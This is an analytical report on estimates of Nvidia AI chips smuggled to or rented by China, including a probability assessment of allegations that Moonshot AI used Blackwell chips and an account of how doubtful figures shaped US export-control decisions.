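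The agreement therefore provides much weaker support than three independent studies would. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure directly from CNAS and modelled 2025 in a similar way. Epoch used CNAS's vendor numbers and sales volumes for its resale side, and thanked the CNAS authors and ChinaTalk's analyst for feedback. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical vendor sells, all three totals are affected. Epoch's list of diversion cases adds the most new evidence, but ChinaTalk also used one of those cases, Supermicro.

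That case shows how much a single news story can change an estimate. Before the charges, ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 H100e. Afterwards, it raised the lower bound of its range, and the median rose by 30%. CNAS's revision was even larger. In October 2023, it estimated a 50% chance that smugglers would bring more than 12,500 chips into China in 2024 if they made a concerted effort. Less than two years later, its median for the same year was 11 times as high.

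Events also cast doubt on CNAS's model of the trade. It modelled small vendors that use shell companies separately from cloud companies that buy tens of thousands of chips and divert some of them. It gave only a 20% chance that the cloud route was in use on a large scale in 2024. Yet Megaspeed is a cloud company, and prosecutors allege that Company-1 in the Supermicro case posed as the real user of a similar quantity of servers. If most smuggled chips travel in a few very large orders, counting small vendors is a poor way to estimate them, even if it gives a plausible total.

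Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't depend on vendor counts. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz analysed the $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of server trade in 2024–25. At the average price in the Supermicro case, Epoch's 466,000 smuggled chips would have cost about $14.6 billion, so the gap could account for a little over a fifth of them. This is compatible with Epoch's estimate, but innocent explanations for the gap would be too, and the data cover only one route.

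A newer figure may be considerably higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 4 December 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to as many as 1.5 million GPUs, which implies one kilowatt each. At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip that Epoch uses for H100 servers, it would be about 1.1 million. The total would be within Epoch's interval if all the chips were H100s, but could be well above it if many were Blackwells. The figure may also cover most of 2026, and it could include lawfully bought H20s, of which ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 1.5 million.

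### Smuggled as a share of what?

Researchers have expressed smuggled chips as a share of several different totals. Epoch compares them with all the AI chips physically in China. Its median estimate of 660,000 H100e would be roughly a third of that total, and the top of its interval would be more than half.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, and ChinaTalk puts this remote access at about 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It estimates another 460,000 from lawful foreign purchases and 904,000 from Chinese manufacturers. Adding its 452,000 of smuggled chips gives a total of about 2.8 million. Including the rented chips makes the smuggled share much smaller:

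| Smuggling estimate | Share of chips in China | Share including chips rented abroad |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, 452,000 H100e | 25% | 16% |
| Epoch, 660,000 H100e | 35% | 23% |

(The Epoch row assumes 1.2 million H100e of lawful and Chinese-made chips, since Epoch describes its nearly 300,000 of allegations as a quarter of that amount, and uses ChinaTalk's figure for rented chips.)

The smuggled share of chips located in China is more useful for judging how well the United States enforces its export controls, because renting chips abroad was mostly legal through 2025. Rented chips should be included in the total when judging how much smuggling contributes to what Chinese developers can do. Even then, the share doesn't show how much computing power China would lose if smuggling stopped, since buyers might rent more instead.

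Rented computing is in some ways harder to estimate than smuggling, because cloud companies don't publish how much they supply to Chinese customers. King (2026) calculated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that even a modest share of US cloud capacity could be adding over 60% to China's computing power. ChinaTalk's figures imply an addition of about 56%.

A headline figure can also combine smuggled and rented chips. Grunewald (2026) wrote in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that together they probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. In ChinaTalk's figures they come to 52%, but more than two thirds of that is rented. Repeating the claim as "half of China's chips are smuggled" would overstate the smuggled share about threefold.

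CNAS estimated smuggled chips as a share of the computing power China acquired during 2024, rather than of its accumulated total. The median estimate was 10% for training and 6% for serving users. The share is lower for serving users because CNAS assumed that developers use the H20 far more efficiently than the H100 for that work, so the large legal supply of H20s makes up more of the total.

Comparisons with the rest of the world can change in the same way. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), published in early April, estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that Epoch added smuggled chips on 30 April. At its median estimate, these are about 3% of the world total, so including them would raise China's share to more than 8% even if no chips moved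 that month. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch was using customs records to estimate that about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in China. Because these estimates differ in method and in which chips they count, they do not show that China's share doubled in six months.

ChinaTalk tried to check its total of 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by estimating how much computing China needs. A colleague working separately arrived at the same number, but the match supports the total less than it seems to. The demand estimate starts with 237,000 H100e running continuously to serve users. It divides this by 55% to allow for idle time and adds a training fleet of 128,000, for a total of about 558,000 installed chips. It then divides by 20%, the assumed share of all China's chips that are working at any moment, to reach about 2.8 million.

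ChinaTalk's estimate appears to count some idle chips twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips that are waiting for work. Only about 271,000 H100e would be busy on average, including training. Dividing that by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half of ChinaTalk's answer. Even without this problem, dividing 558,000 by ChinaTalk's plausible range of 10–30% for the share of chips at work gives 1.9 million to 5.6 million, so a wide range of supply estimates would have seemed to match.

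### Why the total cannot be divided among developers

A national total is an upper limit on how many chips any one company could have smuggled, but it is usually too high to be useful. Alexandr Wang claimed in January 2025 that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, so the relevant total is for 2024. Epoch's median estimate for that year is 159,000 H100e, of which DeepSeek would have needed nearly a third. It would have needed more than three quarters of the total at the low end of Epoch's interval (64,000) and about an eighth at the high end (419,000). Wang's claim looks far-fetched if the low figure is right, but only ambitious if the high one is. All of these totals are also compatible with DeepSeek having no smuggled chips.

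Dividing the national total by the number of developers doesn't show how many chips each one has, because nothing suggests that the chips are evenly spread. ChinaTalk's demand estimate includes five major laboratories, ten mid-sized ones and five state or military-linked organisations. An equal split of Epoch's 660,000 H100e would give each of these 20 organisations 33,000, but a rich developer with good contacts might have several times as many, while one that rents chips abroad or fears US sanctions might have none.

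Many smuggled chips may not belong to AI developers. Epoch groups all Chinese buyers together in its ownership data, and its smuggling model counts chips sold without tracking who uses them. One of the larger orders on Epoch's list, for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million, was for a company that makes electrical appliances.

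## A worked assessment: Moonshot AI and Blackwell chips

On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the Beijing developer Moonshot AI in a post on X of obtaining Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Moonshot had released its Kimi K3 model six days earlier. The accusation can be checked in more ways than most claims about restricted chips, because the evidence that has appeared since includes press reports, a hardware fingerprint and financing documents.

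### What Kratsios wrote

The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* quotes Kratsios as writing that Moonshot "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", and that this was "likely to train its AI models". He published no evidence and did not say how many chips were involved.

"Acquired" suggests a purchase, though it could cover a long lease. Kratsios did not say where the acquired servers were. "Accessed" suggests that Moonshot used someone else's chips over a network, but the two verbs might describe the same machines. "Likely" qualifies only the purpose, so Kratsios presented the acquisition and the access as facts and the training as an inference. He did not mention K3 in this sentence. He named it in a separate accusation, that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to help train K3.

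News stories published the same day blurred these details. Chiacu reported for Reuters that Moonshot had acquired the servers and "had used them in Thailand", which puts the acquired servers in Thailand. Quartz (2026) wrote that Kratsios had accused Moonshot of acquiring banned chips "to build its Kimi K3 system", though it then quoted the original sentence.

### Responses and the Commerce Department's investigation

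Moonshot and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters. China's Commerce Ministry did respond to accusations against Moonshot, but its reply concerned distillation. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation published by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, shows the ministry rejecting the charge and arguing that companies in China and the United States commonly use the technique.

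Moonshot had disclosed that it used H800s for two earlier models, Kimi K2 and K2.5, according to Unemployment Labs. It had not disclosed what it used for K3, according to the Associated Press report *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan* (O'Brien, 2026). Silence about hardware is usually weak evidence, but it is slightly stronger when the company used to disclose its hardware. Moonshot is also a Huawei partner, so Chinese chips were a real possibility before anyone examined the model.

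Kratsios had not coordinated his post with the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg, as cited in The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*. The article adds that the department's export-control office, BIS, began a review a few days later. A BIS spokesperson told The Information that the office was formally investigating whether Chinese firms like Moonshot were getting access to advanced US chips. An administration official said talks about putting Moonshot on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, were preliminary.

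The investigation should not count as confirmation, because Kratsios's post may have prompted it. No finding about Moonshot had become public by early December. BIS added seven companies to the Entity List in November, but Moonshot is not among the seven named in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

### Splitting the claim

Kratsios's sentence, and what people took it to mean, can be divided into six propositions. Each concerns the situation on 22 July 2026.

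- **Use:** Moonshot had used Blackwell chips to develop a model.
- **Ownership:** Moonshot, or a company it controlled, owned some Blackwells.
- **In China:** some of the Blackwells it used were in mainland China, whoever owned them.
- **Rented abroad:** it had rented Blackwells in another country.
- **Illegality:** somebody broke US export law in getting the chips to Moonshot, or Moonshot broke it.
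- **Quantity:** Moonshot held a large number, meaning at least 1,000.

The threshold of 1,000 is arbitrary, but it is the bottom of Unemployment Labs' range for the cluster that trained K3.

### Two suppliers and two kinds of server

About a week after Kratsios's post, The Information gave a different account of where Moonshot got its chips, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. People with knowledge of the matter said Moonshot had hired two Chinese firms with Blackwells in their data centres. Neither firm had enough chips to train K3, so Moonshot had to work out how to join eight-chip servers across several sites.

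Kratsios and The Information both say Moonshot used Blackwells, but they agree on little else. He mentioned GB300s and Thailand, while The Information's sources described eight-chip servers belonging to Chinese firms. If the sources had been repeating his post, they would probably have mentioned Thailand. The differences therefore suggest that their knowledge was at least partly separate, but The Information also had a source in the administration that month, so some overlap is possible. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) relays a report that Moonshot wanted more Blackwells for its next model. Tom's Hardware's summary includes the same plan, so the two articles should count as one piece of evidence.

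The hardware fingerprint in K3's weights complicates The Information's account. It matches the GB200 or GB300, but the eight-chip Blackwell servers that The Information described use the B200 or B300. If Moonshot had trained K3 entirely on those servers, the fingerprint should have matched their chips instead.

Moonshot may have started K3 on one set of machines and continued on another, or The Information's sources may have been wrong about the servers. The partial B200 or B300 match in the earlier Kimi K2.7-Code is some evidence that Moonshot had both kinds. Eight-chip servers in China and GB300s in Thailand would fit all the evidence, but no source has described this arrangement, and an explanation that fits is easy to find after seeing the evidence.

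### The Qingyang documents

In November, Bloomberg reported on financing documents that named Moonshot as the tenant of 32 Super Micro servers with B300 chips. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that the servers were in Qingyang, a computing hub in western China, and belonged to Lingmeixin, a Beijing company whose website describes it as a distributor of drones. Lingmeixin had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, and the documents do not show where that company got them.

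The rent was 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), which Bloomberg estimated was about 350% above the going US rate. The rent works out to 13.5 million yuan per server. That is believable given that the mainland asking price to buy one is more than 20 million yuan, but it is hard to judge without knowing how long the contract ran.

Moonshot disputes the documents. It told Bloomberg that it had no business relationship with the servers' owner and had not taken part in the financing or approved it. That denial would still be true if Moonshot had rented the servers through an intermediary, and it doesn't cover Blackwell chips anywhere else.

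Moonshot may also be innocent, because Lingmeixin could have invented the contract to help it get a loan. It borrowed 200 million yuan from a Beijing bank and pledged both the servers and the Moonshot contract as security, and a famous tenant makes a loan easier to get. But the bank had strong reason to check that the contract was real. Moonshot's name disappeared from the records after Bloomberg asked for comment, so someone may have corrected a false entry or hidden a true one.

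Even if the documents are genuine, they support less than the headline claims. Moonshot signed the deal in August, after K3 had come out, so it did not train K3 on these servers. At eight chips each, the servers would hold 256 chips, about a tenth of the cluster that Unemployment Labs estimates for K3. Moonshot would also have been renting the servers, so the deal is not evidence that it owned any.

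### Signs of renting abroad

Two reports from November concern chips outside China. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, describes Moonshot's attempts to rent chips from specialised cloud companies in Europe. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that Moonshot dropped a plan to use Blackwells in Indonesia after the US announced a rule against such remote access.

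Both show that Moonshot was willing to rent abroad, which makes the Thai claim more believable, but they don't show that it had done so by July. A company with plenty of foreign capacity might not have needed these deals, though developers nearly always want more computing power.

Thailand also appears in other smuggling stories. The Next Web's *The Thai end of the Supermicro chip-smuggling case has a name* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that identifies "Company-1" in the Supermicro indictment as OBON, a Bangkok firm, and lists Alibaba among the eventual customers. One of the seven companies blacklisted in November was Megaspeed's Thai subsidiary. No public evidence connects either firm to Moonshot.

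### The evidence against each proposition

In the table, ++ means strong support, + some support, 0 little or none, and − slight evidence against.

| Evidence | Use | Ownership | In China | Rented abroad | Illegality | Quantity held | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kratsios's post | + | + | 0 | + | + | 0 | US government; may overlap with the report on two suppliers |
| Report on two Chinese suppliers | + | − | + | 0 | + | 0 | Unnamed people; may overlap with Kratsios |
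| Fingerprints in K3 and K2.7-Code | ++ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Independent |
| Estimated size of K3's training run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Depends on the fingerprint |
| Qingyang documents | + | − | + | 0 | + | 0 | Independent, but disputed and from August |
| Talks in Europe and Indonesia | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | 0 | 0 | Unnamed people; separate events |

The row for K3's training run is all zeros because the estimate concerns how many chips Moonshot used, and none of the six propositions is about that. The estimate also assumes that K3 was trained on Blackwells, so it can't be evidence that it was.

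Only Kratsios's post directly supports ownership. The Qingyang documents and the report on two suppliers both describe Moonshot using other companies' machines. This makes ownership a little less likely, because a company with enough of its own chips would have less reason to pay to use someone else's.

### How likely each proposition is

The ranges below are the author's judgement. Two of the propositions are split because illegality depends on whose conduct is assessed, and the number of chips depends on whether rented ones count.

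| Proposition | Author's probability | Observation that would change it most |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot used Blackwells to develop a model | 95–99% | Another team finds that a GB200 does not reproduce K3's starting values |
| It owned some | 35–65% | Audited accounts that list its servers and leases |
| It used some in mainland China | 70–90% | Proof that the Qingyang contract is genuine or forged |
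| It rented some abroad | 75–90% | Billing records from a Thai data centre |
| A supplier broke US export law | 75–95% | A US licence covering the chips |
| Moonshot itself broke US export law | 45–75% | Messages showing what it knew about the chips' origin |
| It used at least 1,000 at once | 75–90% | K3's token count and the length of its training run |
| It owned at least 1,000 | 10–35% | The same audited accounts |

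The figure in the first row is high mainly because of the fingerprint. The remaining doubt is mostly about specially configured AMD chips, which DePue could not rule out for K3.

This near-certainty about use barely affects the estimate for ownership. Suppose that, before the fingerprint, an analyst thought there was an 80% chance that Moonshot had used Blackwells, and a 50% chance that it owned some if it had used any:

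0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

The fingerprint raises the chance of use to 97%. A rented chip leaves the same pattern as a purchased one, so the 50% stays where it was:

0.97 × 0.50 = 48.5%

Use has gone up by 17 points and ownership by less than nine. The same reasoning applies to location. An analyst needs a different kind of evidence to learn more about ownership, and Moonshot may soon provide it. Stan reports that the company plans to list its shares in Hong Kong early next year. A listing prospectus normally includes audited accounts, which should show large server purchases as assets and long rentals as lease commitments, though perhaps not the chip models.

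The legality of the arrangement depends on whether Moonshot "acquired" the chips or "accessed" them. In July 2026, US law largely allowed a Chinese company to rent chips abroad. But since November 2023, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips go. Exporters would therefore have needed a licence for any GB300 servers that Moonshot bought for a Thai data centre.

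Some exporters may have thought otherwise. The Star's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued guidance on 31 May to close a potential loophole for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The department says the requirement had been in force all along. A supplier's confusion might affect the penalty, but the supplier would still have needed a licence.

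If Moonshot owned any Blackwells, or used any in China, a supplier almost certainly broke the law, because nobody has reported a licence for either. The probability that a supplier broke the law should therefore be at least as high as the probability of ownership or of use in China. It is less clear whether Moonshot itself broke the law. US rules forbid people to buy or use goods that they know were exported illegally, so its liability would depend on what it knew. The range is mostly above 50% because it would be hard for a Chinese AI developer to use Blackwells in China without suspecting that they were exported illegally.

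The midpoint of Unemployment Labs' best estimate for K3 is 2,500 chips, which would fill about 313 eight-chip servers or 35 of the large racks that hold GB300s. Moonshot could have rented all of them. The estimated probability that Moonshot owned at least 1,000 Blackwells is low because it would need to have owned some at all and bought them in bulk, and the only reported details of its supply concern other companies' machines.

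### A model assessment and a bad one

A short written assessment could read as follows:

Moonshot AI almost certainly used Nvidia Blackwell chips to develop Kimi K3 (95–99%). Patterns in the model's published weights match the GB200 or GB300, and this evidence does not depend on the US official who accused the company. Moonshot probably also used Blackwells inside China (70–90%) and rented some abroad (75–90%), but both judgements rely mainly on one official and unnamed insiders. Whether it owned any is uncertain (35–65%). Training K3 took an estimated 1,000 to 8,000 chips, if Blackwells did most of the training. Supplying them in China required a US licence, and nobody has reported one. Renting abroad was largely legal at the time. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in July 2026 and had announced no finding by 5 December.

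Here is a bad version, written from the same evidence:

> The White House has confirmed that Moonshot AI smuggled thousands of banned GB300 chips into China to train Kimi K3. News reports, a forensic study and leaked contracts all back this up, and Moonshot has refused to deny it. The company's $200 million stockpile violates US export law, and a federal investigation shows how serious the breach is.

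Published accounts contain some of the same mistakes. OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, first presents the claims as accusations, but its AI-generated summary concludes that the actions "constitute intellectual property theft and breach of legal restrictions". The Next Web's article on rented chips makes the opposite mistake, stating that K3 showed Chinese firms could reach Blackwells by "completely legal means". K3 shows that Moonshot had access to Blackwells, but its weights contain no information about whether that access was legal.

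| Words in the bad version | Error |
|---|---|
| "has confirmed" | Kratsios made an allegation and published no evidence for it. |
| "smuggled … into China" | He named only Thailand, and did not describe how Moonshot acquired the servers. |
| "thousands" | He gave no number. This one comes from an estimate of the chips used in training. |
| "GB300" | The fingerprint fits the GB200 equally well. |
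| "to train Kimi K3" | He wrote "likely to train its AI models" and did not name K3 in that sentence. |
| "Multiple news reports" | Many of them repeat a single post. |
| "all back this up" | The fingerprint supports use, not smuggling. The contract is for other chips, which Moonshot allegedly rented after K3's release. |
| "refused to deny it" | Moonshot did not immediately respond in July, and in November it disputed the documents. |
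| "$200 million stockpile" | This is the top estimate of what K3's training cluster would cost to buy. Moonshot may have rented it. |
| "violates US export law" | No court or agency has found this, and some of the alleged use was probably legal. |
| "investigation shows" | An investigation can begin because of an allegation, and this one began days after Kratsios's post. |

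## How unconfirmed figures reach policy

The Commerce Department began investigating Moonshot a few days after Kratsios's post, but the timing alone doesn't show that the post caused the investigation. The same problem comes up with most chip decisions of 2025 and 2026. A lawmaker quotes a number, the government later changes a rule, and people assume the number was the reason. Better evidence would be a decision document that relies on the figure, or an account from someone who took part. By that standard, the decision with the clearest reported link to a doubtful figure loosened the controls, and the figure concerned Huawei's production rather than smuggling.

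### DeepSeek's chips in Congress

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Nine days later, the leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a bipartisan panel on competition with China's Communist Party, asked the national security adviser to consider restricting the H20. They gave no chip count but wrote that DeepSeek's model "made extensive use" of H20s, citing a blog post. DeepSeek, however, had disclosed only H800s for V3, the model on which it built R1. The leaders also wanted strict licensing for Singapore, which accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue. That figure is reliable because it comes from Nvidia's accounts, but it reflects where Nvidia sends its bills, and the leaders noted in their letter that most of the goods went elsewhere.

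On 3 February, Senators Warren and Hawley (2025) wrote to Howard Lutnick, the nominee for commerce secretary, that DeepSeek had needed a "large cache" of chips, including H800s and "possibly" H100s. "Possibly" was fair, because their source for the H100s was a news story about an investigation into whether DeepSeek had obtained chips through Singapore. Nvidia had lawfully sold H800s for months because the first US rule left a gap, and the senators thought the H20 was another such gap. That argument doesn't depend on DeepSeek having H100s or any secret stockpile.

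*DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report published on 16 April by the House Select Committee on the CCP, cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips, made up of the familiar 50,000 Hoppers and 10,000 older A100s. The report listed the four chip models but gave no evidence of its own for the count. Half of the estimated 60,000 were H20s, which had needed a licence for only a week when the report came out.

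The committee was less careful about Singapore, writing that the authorities there had charged three people over illegal exports of Nvidia chips "to DeepSeek". The charges were for fraud, and Singapore's minister did not know for certain where the servers involved had ended up.

The committee's later descriptions of its findings became more confident. On the day of publication, House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) still used "reportedly" and "may have been", but described the chips as ones DeepSeek had used to develop its model, rather than ones it could use. Nine days later, the committee's newsletter, *The Select* (2025), announced a report "revealing that U.S.-made Nvidia chips were illicitly diverted" to DeepSeek. In a January 2026 letter to the Commerce Department (House Select Committee on the CCP,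 2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, stated without qualification that DeepSeek "runs on advanced NVIDIA chips restricted from export to China". The footnote to that sentence leads back to *DeepSeek Unmasked*.

By January 2026 there was better evidence that DeepSeek had restricted chips, including what three people had told Reuters about H100s. Moolenaar could have cited that evidence, but he cited the committee's own report instead, which made an outside firm's estimate look like the result of a congressional investigation.

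The committee did obtain new records. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the committee's leaders asked Nvidia for information on customers from 11 Asian countries, and Moolenaar's letter quotes internal Nvidia documents that the committee later received. According to one document, DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.788 million H800-hours. DeepSeek had published the same number in December 2024, so Nvidia's staff may have copied it. The figure covers only H800 use and gives no information about H100s or the size of DeepSeek's stock.

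### The H20 licence requirement

The House Select Committee's report on DeepSeek could not have caused the H20 restriction, although a law firm's summary, Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025), describes both as events of the same week. Nvidia (2025) told investors that the government had informed it of the licence requirement on 9 April, a week before the committee published its report.

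Senator Warren was also late in urging Lutnick to act quickly on the H20. She wrote to him on 15 April because she had read that his department had dropped the idea after a dinner attended by Nvidia's chief executive. The government had told Nvidia of the requirement six days earlier, and Nvidia made it public the day she wrote. In the letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she cites industry reports of at least $16 billion in Chinese orders for H20s and states that these "translate into over a million chips". That implies a price of less than $16,000 per chip, and the total includes orders that Nvidia had presumably not filled.

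The letters of January and February are more likely to have influenced the decision, since both came before it and asked for exactly this measure. But in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, Nellis and Freifeld report that the restriction was due to a concern that the H20's fast connections made it suitable for supercomputers. That concern is about the chip's design and doesn't depend on whether DeepSeek had 30,000 H20s.

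In July 2025 the administration decided to let H20 sales resume. Several senators called this "an abrupt departure" from its April position (Senator Warner's office, 2025). Moolenaar also objected, citing *DeepSeek Unmasked* as evidence that H20s had been instrumental in creating R1. In his letter (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), he proposed instead allowing exports of chips only slightly better than the best current Chinese ones. Under such a rule, overestimating Huawei's technology would automatically allow Nvidia to sell stronger chips to China.

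### How many chips could Huawei make?

The main argument for selling Nvidia's chips to China was that Huawei would otherwise take the market. If Huawei could supply Chinese developers with enough good chips, the United States would lose sales under a ban without holding China back much. If it couldn't, Nvidia's chips would relieve a shortage. The argument therefore depended on how many chips Huawei could make, and the US government's figures for this differed enormously in 2025.

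On 12 June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports the number along with Kessler's warning against "a false sense of security". The hearing was on his agency's budget, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's notice, *Bureau of Industry and Security FY26 Budget* (2025). Together, the low figure and the warning suggested that the controls worked but needed more money. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* mentions only the reassuring figure in its title.

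Others in Washington described a much stronger competitor. That month David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, estimated that China was only one and a half to two years behind in chip design, as Jacobs reported in *US tech czar warns China is only two years behind*. Jensen Huang later put the gap in chipmaking at "nanoseconds", a claim that ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* argues against. Sacks's estimate is compatible with Kessler's, because a company can design a good chip and still be unable to make many.

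An unconfirmed production figure was reportedly part of the reasoning behind Trump's December 2025 approval of H200 sales to China. Axios' *What to know about Nvidia's Chinese competitors* (2025) relays a Bloomberg story in which unnamed sources attributed the decision to a belief that Huawei already offered systems comparable to Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware, citing the same story, adds that officials had concluded Huawei could make "a few million" Ascend 910C chips in 2026, while recent reports had put Huawei's plan at 600,000. The White House's public statement did not mention production, and nobody has published the analysis behind the officials' conclusion.

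The same month, Chris McGuire, a former US official at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the estimates in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. He argued against loosening the restrictions and tested his argument with what he considered a very aggressive assumption of 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei did make 800,000 that year, and its median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million.

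| Estimate | For 2025 | For 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler, June 2025 | 200,000 at most | |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, cited by McGuire | 300,000–400,000 | |
| SemiAnalysis, cited by McGuire | 200,000–300,000 | |
| US officials, reported in December 2025 | | "A few million" 910Cs |
| McGuire's aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI, looking back at 2025 | 800,000 | 1.5 million, of which 430,000 are 910Cs |

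If Epoch is right, Kessler's figure was a quarter of the true one, and the officials behind the H200 decision made a larger error by overestimating. Their figure of three million 910Cs is about seven times Epoch's estimate for that model and twice its estimate for all of Huawei's AI chips.

Part of the disagreement probably arises because the estimates count different things. Kessler spoke of "production capacity", which may have excluded chips assembled from foreign parts. Much of Huawei's 2025 output used processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and stockpiled South Korean memory. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reported a think-tank estimate that was much closer to Epoch's.

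Dies are also easy to mistake for chips. Each 910C chip contains two dies and needs memory to work. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish no more than 300,000 chips, because it lacked memory. In its longer forecast, SemiAnalysis calculated that China's factories could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if they made nothing else. An official who read such a forecast as a count of finished chips could easily arrive at "a few million", though there is no public evidence that anyone did.

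These errors matter less than they seem to for the choice of whether to sell, though. Epoch converts Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 to 880,000 H100e and Nvidia's 5.9 million to 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power. Even three million 910Cs would have come to about 2.3 million H100e, a tenth of Nvidia's output. The analysts McGuire was competing with reached similar results. Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited public estimates that US firms would make at least 50 times as much computing power as Chinese ones in 2026, and Feith, a witness before Congress, cited an IFP estimate of 1–2% for Huawei.

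The technology policy think tank ITIF (2025) objected that comparing single chips misses Huawei's strategy of linking many weaker chips into one large system. Huawei's CloudMatrix connects 384 chips, while Nvidia's rack connects 72. This is a good reason to believe a Huawei system can compete with an Nvidia one, but the strategy doesn't help with the chip shortage, because each Huawei system uses more than five times as many chips. McGuire calculated that even on his aggressive assumption, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027.

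McGuire also considered what would happen if Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026, which would have provided more than three times the computing power that Epoch expects from Huawei that year. At a House hearing in January, former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger said the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, while the White House's top technology adviser defended them, as The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports. Beijing let in so few H200s that these effects had little chance to appear. Within a week of the announcement, Sacks said that China was "rejecting our chips", according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

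### Claims that smuggling was small

The people who wanted to sell more chips abroad also offered a low figure, claiming that smuggling amounted to little or nothing. In May 2025 Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, and pointed out that Nvidia's newest systems weigh nearly two tons. Sacks made the same argument in June, saying people talked about the chips as though someone could carry them off in a briefcase.

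The weight argument is sound for a rack of 72 Blackwells but weak for the eight-chip servers that smugglers reportedly preferred, which fit in a large crate. Prosecutors allege that in the weeks just before Huang spoke, the defendants in the Supermicro case sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China.

Huang may not have known of any diversion. But listeners tend to take "we have seen no evidence" to mean "we looked and found nothing", and Nvidia had not described any search likely to find a smuggling ring.

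That month, the administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to countries such as Malaysia. No public document shows that the low smuggling estimates led to this decision, and industry and allied governments had objected to the rule on other grounds. By the end of the year, senators opposed to looser controls had cited the Financial Times' report of $1 billion in smuggled chips in a letter on H200 sales, published by the Senate Banking Committee.

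### Holding off on DeepSeek

By 2026 the evidence that DeepSeek had restricted chips was much stronger, but the US government had done less than its own officials recommended. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, cites a Reuters report that in 2025 an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. As of June 2026 the administration had not listed them, because it was wary of raising tensions with Beijing.

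A better chip count would probably not have prevented the delay in listing DeepSeek. The officials who approved the listing already considered the company a security risk, partly because of its alleged help to China's military, and those who delayed it were worried about diplomacy, so the delay is not evidence that the government doubted the smuggling claims. In July, both parties complained to Kessler about the stalled list, according to Legis1.

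Around the same time, officials also worried that Chinese companies had bought Blackwells through foreign subsidiaries without breaking any rule they recognised. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, traces the confusion to the changes of May 2025. The Commerce Department issued its guidance without saying how many chips had moved. It didn't need a figure, because if it thought such sales required a licence, one unlicensed sale was enough reason to say so.

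### The remote access rule

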